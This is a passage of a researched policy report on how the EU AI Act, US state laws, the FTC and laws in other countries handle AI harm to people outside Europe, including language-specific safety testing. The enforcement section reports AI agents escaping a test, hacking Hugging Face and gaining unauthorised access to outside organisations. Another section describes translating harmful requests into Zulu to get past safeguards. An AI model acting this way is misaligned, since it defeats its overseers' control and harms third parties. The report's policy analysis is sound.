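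Neither reading would much help a woman in Nairobi who asks in Swahili whether a malaria drug is safe in pregnancy and gets the wrong answer. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, but a bad answer in Swahili usually comes from a lack of capability, and older and smaller models make the same kind of mistake. If millions of people relied on one advanced model for medical advice, its errors might count as a threat to public health, and Recital 110 mentions reliability. The risk would still have to meet the other conditions in Article 3(65).

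A woman in Kraków who asks the same question in Polish gets little more protection from Article 55. Her advantage comes from European consumer protection and product safety law, which Article 2 leaves in force and which courts and authorities nearby can apply to a company doing business there.

### A rule about local conditions, for other products

The Act comes closest to requiring local tests in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans. Under *Article 10* (European Commission), training and testing data must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the provider intends the system to be used. Under *Recital 122* (Mishcon de Reya), the Act presumes that a provider complies with this rule if it trains and tests the system on data that reflect that setting.

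Article 10(4) does not limit the setting to Europe. If a company in Lisbon sold the same recruitment system for use in Portugal and Angola, the literal wording would cover Angolan conditions too. But the company defines the intended purpose in its instructions and sales materials, so it could describe the European product as one for Portugal and sell a separate version in Angola. The Act would not apply to the Angolan version unless someone used its output in the EU.

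The rule does not apply to general-purpose models as such. The drafters may have attached it to finished systems because a model that drafts emails, writes code and answers medical questions has no single intended setting. The rule also isn't in force yet. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

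### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail about testing is in the voluntary Code of Practice. Providers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show the Commission an adequate alternative way of complying. Independent experts drafted the Code's part on systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

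The Code mostly follows the narrow reading. Its objectives, in the European Commission's text, include protection "against harmful effects of AI in the Union", almost the same phrase as in Article 1. One of the three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk in Appendix 1.2.1 is a significant impact on the Union market, so a signatory could argue that a risk without such an impact falls outside its commitments.

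Every signatory must nevertheless assess four risks the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The descriptions of these risks do not limit where the victims live. A signatory chooses which scenarios to study, so it could include the Kenyan election or study only European elections.

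A full-text search of the chapter found no requirement that signatories test in any particular language, country or region. The provisions where one might expect such a requirement do not specify any of these.

| Provision | What signatories must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.2 | Run state-of-the-art evaluations in the relevant "modalities", such as text, images or audio | The language of the text or speech |
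| Measure 5.1 | Use safeguards that hold up when people try to defeat them | The languages in which people try |
| Appendix 3.2 | Draw out the model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and match its expected use | Where the expected users live |
| Appendix 3.3 | Test whether the safeguards work and whether people have got round them | The languages of the tests |
| Appendix 3.4 | Give qualified teams enough access, staff and time, usually at least 20 business days | Any knowledge of languages or countries |
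| Appendix 3.5 | Bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless an early search finds none or the model is no riskier than an earlier safe one | Where the evaluators come from |

Some of the Code's general terms could support wider testing. Evaluations must have "external validity", meaning that their results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Most ChatGPT users write in languages other than English, so English results alone would be a doubtful guide to its behaviour. The Code also suggests community consultations, interviews with vulnerable groups and feedback from users. But these are examples from which signatories can choose, and the external validity requirement applies only to tests for systemic risks. It would therefore support testing how a model answers questions in Swahili about nerve agents, but not about malaria drugs.

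### An attacker can write in any language

The best argument that the Act already requires tests in languages from outside Europe concerns attacks on Europe itself.

1. Every signatory has to assess whether its model could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or major cyber attack.
2. Its tests must match the abilities of likely misusers and must check whether its safeguards survive deliberate attempts to defeat them.
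3. A misuser in Lyon can have a request translated into Zulu, a trick that researchers have described publicly since 2023.
4. A provider that tests refusals only in English, or only in the EU's official languages, has therefore failed to match even an unskilled misuser.

This argument works on the narrow reading because the victims are in Europe. The wording of Article 55 also supports it, since providers must assess the "sources" of a systemic risk and the article sets no limit on where those sources lie. A model that fails to refuse a harmful request in Zulu is a source of danger to people in Lyon. Under the Code, signatories should also interpret its measures in light of their purpose, so the lack of an explicit reference to language doesn't justify ignoring a known weakness.

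Appendix 3.3 supports the argument more strongly than Appendix 3.2. Appendix 3.2 is mainly about capability. Testers may use a version of the model without safeguards to measure the most help it could give, and it will often perform best in English. Appendix 3.3 is about the safeguards, where language matters more. A thorough tester would check whether the model refuses in Zulu and, if it doesn't, whether an attacker could use the answer. Lee and colleagues' Korean results show why both checks are needed.

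Under this argument, a provider doesn't have to test every language. The Code requires tests of appropriate breadth and depth, and the amount of testing depends on how heavily the provider relies on each safeguard. A provider that had removed dangerous biology from its training data, and could show that the model had not learned it, would rely less on refusals in any language.

Even a diligent provider would choose which languages to test based on how useful they are to attackers. It would concentrate on those in which the safeguards are weak but the model still works well enough to help an attacker. A language in which the model works poorly is of little use for planning an attack, so the provider might not test it even if 20 million people speak it.

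An attacker outside Europe, in Lagos or São Paulo for example, can also attack a hospital network in Milan. The Code's definition of a model covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including widely used versions and versions with few safeguards. If a provider offered a version with weaker filters only in Africa, the provider's assessment should arguably include the danger that version posed to Europe.

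But none of this covers the woman in Nairobi who asked about malaria drugs. She isn't trying to misuse the model, and her injury would have no noticeable effect on the Union market. A model could pass every misuse test in Swahili and still give her the wrong answer every time. Preparing for those tests could even make the model refuse harmless questions like hers.

### Other languages spoken in the EU

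The EU has 24 official languages, but its residents speak many more. Many speak Arabic, Turkish, Russian or Ukrainian, and Catalan has more speakers than several of the official languages. Article 2 refers to affected people "located in the Union", without regard to citizenship or language, so a Somali speaker in Stockholm has the same claim to protection as a Swedish speaker.

This gives providers a reason to test models in some languages of unrepresented markets, even on the narrow reading. A test of whether a model can manipulate European voters would be incomplete if it left out every voter who gets their news in Turkish or Arabic. The Code also lists non-discrimination among the subjects signatories must draw on when they look for systemic risks.

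The benefit to people elsewhere would be uneven, because Turkish and Arabic have many speakers in Europe but Chichewa and Burmese have few. Problems that affect only a small community are unlikely to have a "significant impact on the Union market". Tests designed for Arabic speakers in Berlin might cover German clinics and German law, and so reveal little about the quality of advice in Sudan.

### Must a provider report a death abroad?

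Suppose the woman in Nairobi takes the wrong drug because of the model's answer and dies. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health". The definition doesn't require that person to have lived in Europe, and it refers to EU law only in the part about fundamental rights.

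Taken literally, the Act therefore requires the provider to report her death. The rules for high-risk systems support this reading by contrast. Article 73 requires providers of those systems to report an incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred, which assumes that it occurred in the EU. Under Article 55, the provider reports to the AI Office, and to national authorities only "as appropriate", so it has somewhere to report a death outside the EU.

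The Act's wording supports covering harm outside the Union more strongly for serious incidents than for systemic risk, because the definition of a serious incident doesn't mention the Union market. A provider could still argue that the Act as a whole aims to prevent harm in the Union, or that Article 55 concerns only incidents connected with systemic risks. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents with high-risk systems, but expressly left out the duty for general-purpose models.

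Under Commitment 9 of the Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. The period begins when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. Signatories must look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the media, social media and research papers, and must help users to report them. The Code doesn't specify which countries' media they must check. The ten days may never begin if nobody at the company reads Swahili newspapers and the woman's family never learns that the chatbot was wrong.

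A report can also affect later testing. The signatory must investigate the cause, tell the AI Office what it plans to do, and use what it learns when it assesses systemic risks. A provider might therefore have to explain a death in Nairobi to the AI Office even though it had no duty to run the test that could have prevented it.

### The failed ban on exports

Lawmakers once directly considered protecting people abroad. The Act bans a few uses of AI, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the Act, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). One of its amendments would have applied the Act to EU-based providers that sold banned systems outside the EU. Parliament reasoned that practices that violate fundamental rights in Europe are equally unacceptable elsewhere.

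Other lawmakers were reluctant to ban such exports. In Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, the organisation's adviser Mher Hakobyan called this "a flagrant double-standard". He pointed out that China had used digital surveillance products from French, Swedish and Dutch companies in its mass surveillance of Uyghurs, and that police in occupied East Jerusalem had used cameras from a Dutch company.

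The negotiators left the export ban out of the final Article 2. The Act's prohibition on "placing on the market" refers only to the EU market, so a European company can sell a system abroad that it may not sell at home, unless another law prevents it. The amendments of July 2026 kept this limit when they added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

The negotiators met in private, and the Act doesn't explain why they dropped the clause. One possible reason is that the EU usually controls exports through trade law, which already requires licences for some surveillance technology. That would be a reason to put the ban in a different law, but the existing licensing rules don't ban everything the AI Act prohibits, so Amnesty's criticism still has merit.

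The episode also weakens the broad reading of systemic risk. Negotiators who rejected an explicit ban on exporting the most objectionable systems are unlikely to have created an unstated duty to assess harm to people in importing countries. This evidence is only indirect, and the two measures would have affected different companies. An export ban would have cost European companies sales, whereas a wider duty to assess the most advanced models would have fallen mostly on American and Chinese companies.

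### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

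The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), and covered copyright, transparency and the safety of the most advanced models. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), it is new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

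In the incidents that summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Her list does not include testing in different languages, although questions about evaluation or monitoring could cover it.

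Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2 exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Commission can reply that Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' answers, and that formal investigations could begin that month.

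The Commission can probably pursue the Hugging Face case without settling whether harm outside Europe counts. The case might have raised that question because the company has its headquarters in New York, but the company also has staff and many users in Europe.

高 reports that the AI Office has opened a complaints tool to any person or organisation, so people outside the EU, such as the family in Nairobi, can at least complain. They would have to point to a breach of the Act, though, and a wrong answer about a malaria drug is probably not one. The family might do better to complain that the provider had failed to report the death.

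Even if the Commission upheld a complaint, its strongest remedies would apply to the EU market. A provider that had to fix a model might change the weights for everyone, but it could instead withdraw the model from the EU and leave the service in Kenya unchanged.

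## Can other countries' laws fill the gap?

Most leading developers of general-purpose models are American, so American authorities can reach their laboratories and bank accounts directly. Countries such as Kenya and Vietnam have a stronger interest in how models affect their own people, but they have to regulate companies whose staff, servers and money are mostly elsewhere.

### Three American state laws

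California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The three laws cover "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for handling "catastrophic risk", follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

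A catastrophic risk, in the text of SB 53 that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
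- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York uses the same definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois version "virtually identical".

The definition doesn't specify where the victims must be. Suppose a model that nobody is supervising hacks Ghana's power grid and 60 hospital patients die. Read literally, the law requires a developer to consider that risk just as if the patients were in Fresno. A developer could object that courts often presume a state's laws stop at its borders, and that the findings at the start of SB 53 mention benefits for Californians. The presumption should carry less weight here, because the law regulates what the developer assesses and publishes, not the foreign accident. American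 law is therefore easier to read as covering large-scale deaths abroad than the EU's definition of systemic risk, which requires an impact on the Union market.

The property threshold works against poorer countries, though. An attack that destroyed 10,000 homes worth $300,000 each would cause $3 billion in damage, three times the threshold. If the homes were worth $20,000 each, the damage would be $200 million, and the attack would count only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

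None of this covers the woman in Nairobi who took the wrong malaria drug. Wrong medical advice isn't one of the three kinds of conduct, and a thousand deaths from separate conversations would not count as a single incident. Her death isn't a reportable "critical safety incident" either, because a single death or injury is enough for a report only if it results from someone tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or from loss of control over the model.

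None of the three laws requires safety tests in any particular language. Developers must list "the languages supported by the frontier model", but the laws don't define "supported". A company could therefore list Swahili after testing its safeguards only in English.

The list could still have some legal effect. The laws prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer would need evidence to claim that its bioweapon safeguards worked in every supported language. A large developer must also comply with its own framework, so a promise there to test those safeguards in Swahili would be enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation in New York and $3 million for later ones. A developer could most easily avoid that liability by making no promises about languages.

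From 2028, Illinois will also require annual independent audits. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, called for auditors with expertise in frontier model safety but did not mention languages. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must publish a redacted copy of each audit within 30 days, so a regulator in Nairobi could at least read that copy.

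Incident reports are much less open. The last two Illinois entries below come from the earlier version of the bill.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who else may see the reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
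| Anonymised yearly summary | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |

California's list leaves out foreign governments. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is worded broadly enough to include a Kenyan ministry, but the state office decides whether to share anything. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The laws don't specify that the authority must be American, so for a danger in Mombasa it could arguably be the Kenyan police.

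Members of the public can also report incidents, and none of the laws requires them to be residents. The states must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which will cover nearly every major model. However, it does not let victims sue.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can do for foreigners

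The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act without waiting for a catastrophe. In 2006, Congress made clear in the SAFE WEB Act that this includes some practices in foreign commerce. Under section 5(a)(4) (U.S. Code, 2018), such a practice is covered if it is likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States or if it involves "material conduct occurring within the United States". A practice that meets the second condition can therefore be covered even if every victim is foreign.

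In 2009, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Best Priced Brands, a Californian company that sold electronics only to people in Britain, with help from the British consumer regulator (FTC, 2023). Customers thought they were dealing with a British shop, then faced unexpected import duties and high cancellation fees. The FTC reached a settlement that restricted these practices. In a later case against the clothing retailer Fashion Nova, it sent more than $500,000 in refunds to customers in 169 other countries.

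A court accepted fairly ordinary American connections as material conduct in a case against Hardwire Interactive, which sold skin creams and other products through "risk-free" trials. Customers thought they were paying about $5 for shipping, but Hardwire charged them the full price and signed them up for monthly deliveries. According to the FTC's *Answering Brief for the Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the court pointed to Hardwire's use of American telecommunications, website, marketing and payment services. Hardwire promised to cut its American ties and asked to continue the scheme abroad, but the court temporarily banned the scheme worldwide. The case is weaker support than Best Priced Brands for protecting foreigners when no Americans are harmed, because the scheme also took more than $50 million from Americans and the brief is the agency's own argument for upholding the order.

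A company that trains a model in San Francisco, decides there what the model should refuse, and runs it on American servers has far more material conduct in the United States than Hardwire did. It would be harder to prove that the company did something unfair or deceptive.

If a provider advertised in Kenya that it had tested its Swahili health advice, and it hadn't, the FTC would have a straightforward deception case. If the provider had made no claims about the advice, the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair, which requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The provider would point to its warnings to consult a doctor and the Kenyans who got good advice.

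The FTC has enforced companies' promises to foreigners. It accused CafePress, an American online retailer, of breaking data-protection commitments it had made to European consumers under a voluntary programme. A public commitment to test models in users' languages could become enforceable in a similar way.

But the FTC chooses its cases, and it told Congress in 2023 that it used the 2006 law primarily to protect Americans. Its *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) is almost entirely about fraud against Americans. Yet more than 61% of the cross-border complaints the FTC had received since 2019 came from foreign consumers complaining about American businesses. The cross-border powers also expire on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews them. Miller (2026) reported in *Cross-border fraud crackdown an ongoing priority, FTC tells Congress* that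 the agency had again asked for them to be made permanent.

The same law may be more useful to a Kenyan regulator for getting evidence. By mid-2023, the FTC had issued more than 140 demands for information on behalf of 21 foreign agencies from eight countries. A regulator that can't compel a Californian company to hand over its Swahili test results could ask the FTC to demand them, although the FTC could refuse.

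### Laws in the countries where people use the models

Several governments outside the EU and the United States have written their own rules, with very different legal force.

| Country | Status | Foreign companies | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | AI law in force since 1 March 2026 | Covers AI activities in Vietnam | Left to government decrees |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act in force since 22 January 2026 | Covers conduct abroad that affects Korea's market or users | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
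| India | Voluntary guidelines, published in November 2025 | Bound only by other laws | None under the guidelines |
| Brazil | Bill approved by the Senate in December 2024, then sent to the lower house | Would cover AI supplied or used in Brazil | 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per violation |
| Nigeria | Data Protection Act in force since 2023 | Covers companies abroad that process data about people in Nigeria | 2% of annual revenue or 10 million naira, whichever is higher |

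None of the five specifies which languages a developer must test a general-purpose model in. South Korea requires safety measures for models above 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's, and makes large foreign companies without a Korean office appoint a representative there. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and even after that, a $20,000 fine would hardly matter to a company the size of Google.

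Nigeria's law covers personal data, so it would apply if a chatbot leaked someone's medical history but probably not if it recommended the wrong drug. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, but it is advice to governments and doesn't bind companies.

Vietnam's law is the first comprehensive AI law in Southeast Asia. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a contact point in the country, and those whose systems need certification before use must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Systems that were already running have a year to comply, or 18 months, until September 2027, if they are used in healthcare, education or finance.

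Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, reports that on 27 February, two days before the law took effect, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium. The government went ahead on schedule. Kashyap thinks delays can be reasonable, and notes that the EU postponed some of its rules because the technical standards weren't ready. But Kashyap argues that during a delay, banks and hospitals should have to check the systems they buy, in their customers' languages and on local data.

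Under this approach, a regulator in Hanoi that may struggle to reach a company in California can still easily inspect a Vietnamese hospital. Singapore's central bank already supervises banks this way. Its guidance on AI isn't binding, but banks know that inspectors will ask about it. Kashyap also wants institutions to insist on contracts that give them advance notice of model updates and the right to suspend use.

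Zhang and colleagues found that results in some languages help predict results in others, so Kashyap goes too far in writing that results on English data reveal nothing about how a model reads Thai medical notes. But prediction isn't a substitute for testing, so the recommendation still holds. A large bank could follow it more easily than a rural clinic, which has no one to run the tests and little influence over a supplier. The woman in Nairobi used a chatbot on her own phone, so there was no bank or hospital for a regulator to hold responsible.

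### How Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexual images of real women without their consent, and some of children.

Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI formal notices on 3 and 8 January 2026. It found the replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse after the fact. On 9 January, X limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers but did not remove the capability. The next day, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed on 11 January.

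Neither Malaysia nor Indonesia had an AI law to rely on, so both used their existing powers over online content. Malaysia's government expects to introduce its AI bill in early 2027, and Indonesia's two AI regulations were still waiting for the president's signature in September 2026, according to Kashyap.

On 14 January, X announced two changes. It stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. It also blocked users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing, but only in countries where such images are illegal. The Philippines blocked Grok soon afterwards, then restored it within a week. Malaysia lifted its restrictions on 23 January, after X confirmed additional safeguards. Indonesia did so on 1 February, on the condition that it could block Grok again if the violations resumed.

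The company clearly noticed the blocks, but it is hard to say how much of the change they caused. Britain's regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on the 14th, the day of the new safeguards. The European Commission had already ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok. A company facing all three might have acted even without the blocks. The assurances X later gave Malaysia and Indonesia are better evidence of those countries' influence, because Grok was still unavailable there when X gave them.

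The safeguards were also incomplete. After the announcement, journalists could still make sexualised images with the separate Grok app, and people in a blocked country could get round the block with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

The editing restriction protected women in other unrepresented markets, such as Malawi, as much as women in Malaysia, but the country-by-country block protected women in those markets only if their own country's law prohibited the images and X had recognised that it did.

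### A Kenyan court and a killing in Ethiopia

In the autumn of 2021, during Ethiopia's civil war, Facebook posts attacked Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, and included his photograph and details of where he lived. His son, Abrham Meareg, reported posts to Facebook. On 3 November, gunmen shot the professor outside his home. Eight days later, Facebook told his son that one of the posts had broken its rules.

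In December 2022, the son sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya's High Court. Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian researcher at Amnesty International who had faced abuse on Facebook, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, joined him. They argued that Facebook's ranking algorithm had promoted hateful posts and that Meta had employed too few moderators who understood Ethiopian languages. They asked the court to order changes to the algorithm, more moderators, and a compensation fund of about $2 billion.

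The killing happened in Ethiopia, and Meta's headquarters are in California. The link to Kenya was a moderation centre in Nairobi run by a contractor called Sama, whose staff there reviewed Facebook posts from much of eastern and southern Africa, including Ethiopia. Meta argued that Kenya's courts had no jurisdiction over it. In a separate dispute about moderators' working conditions, Kenya's Court of Appeal had already ruled in September 2024 that workers could sue Meta in Kenya. On 3 April 2025, the High Court ruled that it could hear the Ethiopian case too.

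The ruling didn't decide whether Meta was liable, but it established that a company can face a claim in an African court over harm in a neighbouring country if it makes relevant safety decisions where the court sits. The complaint was that Meta served people in their language without enough staff able to recognise danger in it. A Chichewa speaker might make a similar complaint about a chatbot, although Facebook isn't a general-purpose AI model.

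An AI provider might be harder to sue on this basis. Sama stopped moderating Facebook posts in 2023 and Meta later used moderators in Ghana, so Meta could move the work that gave the Nairobi court jurisdiction. A provider that makes its safety decisions in San Francisco has no equivalent centre in Nairobi. OpenAI once paid Sama's workers there to label violent and sexual text for its safety filters, but a Kenyan court would have to decide whether that work, done several years earlier, was connected closely enough to a wrong answer today.

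Winning would not guarantee payment either. Meta has most of its assets in the United States, so the families might need an American court to enforce a large award. The FTC describes the same difficulty with enforcing American judgments abroad, where the rules vary by country and many countries refuse to enforce civil penalties. If a regulator fines a company with no local assets, blocking the service may be the only sanction it can apply by itself.

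### When a company can afford to leave

X closed its office in Brazil in August 2024 during a dispute over court orders to remove accounts, which left it without the legal representative that Brazilian law required. On 30 August, a Supreme Court judge blocked X across the country and froze local accounts belonging to Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies. X appointed a representative, paid about 28.6 million reais in fines and returned on 8 October. Brazil had roughly 20 million X users and access to some of Musk's money, and its demands required little of X.

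Meta made the opposite choice in Canada, where it removed news from Facebook and Instagram after a 2023 law required it to pay publishers for news. It kept the rest of the service running. Canada is rich and has a capable regulator, but Meta could drop the regulated feature at little cost. A chatbot provider could similarly comply with a strict rule on medical advice by refusing all health questions in Swahili, which would leave the woman in Nairobi without an answer.

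A company may also threaten to leave a country but stay. After Nigeria's consumer protection agency fined Meta $220 million in 2024, Meta said in court papers that it might have to close Facebook and Instagram there. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025, and both services remained available in Nigeria.

Proper safety work in a language costs a provider more than appointing a representative or switching off an image feature. Suppose, using invented figures, that making a model safe in Swahili costs $20 million, and that the provider expects to earn $8 million each from Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda over the period it plans for. If Kenya alone threatens to block the model, the provider would lose $8 million by leaving but spend $20 million to comply. If all three countries threaten a block together, leaving would lose it $24 million, so complying becomes cheaper. Governments that act together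 can therefore demand more than any of them could alone, because a single improvement to the shared weights can serve every country that speaks the language.

India may have enough ChatGPT users to act without partners, but a provider would lose little by leaving a low-income country, where it has few users. A threat to block a chatbot is also less credible because the block would take it away from people who may have no doctor or lawyer to turn to. Blocking wouldn't remove copies of open models that people had already downloaded.

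Officials in Jakarta could see what was wrong with Grok by looking at the pictures it produced. They would need a carefully designed test, and people qualified to grade it, to discover that a chatbot gave dangerous advice in, say, 2% of Javanese conversations about medicine. Without that evidence, a regulator has little basis for threatening to block the chatbot and no good way to tell whether the company has fixed the problem.

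## What have AI companies promised to test, and what do they report testing?

A regulator with no testers of its own has to rely mostly on what providers test and publish. Since 2024, leading providers have signed three international sets of voluntary commitments, in Seoul, New Delhi and Paris. Only the New Delhi commitments call for testing in neglected languages, and those commitments concern how well AI works rather than whether it is safe.

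| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, later 20 | 11 to 13, depending on the account | 9 or 10, depending on the list |
| Subject | Severe risks from advanced models | Data on AI use; how well AI works across languages | Misuse, loss of control, incidents |
| Languages or regions | None | "Underrepresented" languages and cultures | Methods accessible to countries in different regions |
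| Deadline | Safety framework by February 2025 | 2027 summit, for the data on use only | None |
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own | None | None |
| Reporting | Publicly, with more detail for home governments | Through an existing G7 questionnaire | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format |

### Seoul: answering to the home government

The first signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

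Signatories promised to assess severe risks before releasing a model and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds, and to publish a safety framework explaining how they would do all this.

The commitments don't limit these risks to any country, but they give a special role to each company's "home government", the government of the country where it is headquartered. Companies should seek that government's input on thresholds where appropriate, take account of its test results, and share non-public details with it. For OpenAI, Google and Meta, that government is the United States. A Kenyan ministry would get the same details only if a company chose to treat it as another "trusted actor".

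Only some companies met the deadline. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published safety frameworks, according to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Earlier, at the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that, six months later, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute that access.

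### New Delhi: better tests, but of what?

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he asked for the text to be displayed and then gave only a short summary. Later accounts differ on how many companies signed. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues count 13 in *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026), while The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists 11: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers.

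The first commitment is to publish anonymised data on how people use AI. The second is titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", and accounts differ on what it requires companies to do.

- According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), companies will work with governments and local organisations to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for evaluating AI in underrepresented languages and cultures. They keep "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".
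- Singh and colleagues describe a commitment to strengthen the testing of AI systems in those languages and cultures.
- Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it a clear but nonbinding requirement that providers conduct multilingual evaluations.

Suppose a company pays for a set of test questions in Santali, a language with more than seven million speakers, mostly in India, but never runs its own model on them. It would have met the commitment as IANS describes it, but not as Bhatia and colleagues do. The IANS version is probably closer to the official text, because its description of the commitment's purpose is nearly identical to the ministry's wording in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

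By all of these accounts, the commitment neither defines "underrepresented" nor sets a minimum number of languages, so a company that improved its Hindi tests and ignored Santali could probably claim to have kept it. Rediff's *AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi* quotes Vaishnaw as saying that the aim was for AI to work well "especially in the Global South". That suggests a scope beyond India but doesn't specify whether companies should start with Hausa, Khmer or another language.

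Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the two promises as "a pair of safety commitments", but their reported wording is about "effectiveness". Safety and effectiveness sometimes overlap. For example, a health chatbot that recommends ten times the right dose is neither safe nor effective. But a model can be excellent at Tamil and still help a Tamil speaker plan a poisoning, which a test of effectiveness wouldn't detect.

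The choice of words fits the summit's wider agenda. Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in the declarations from the four global AI summits. They found 15 in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in the 2025 Paris declaration and none in New Delhi's, where governments wrote about "secure and trusted AI" instead. The New Delhi declaration also had by far the most signatories, including the United States and China. However, a working group at the New Delhi summit proposed a shared collection of safety-testing tools for countries in the Global South.

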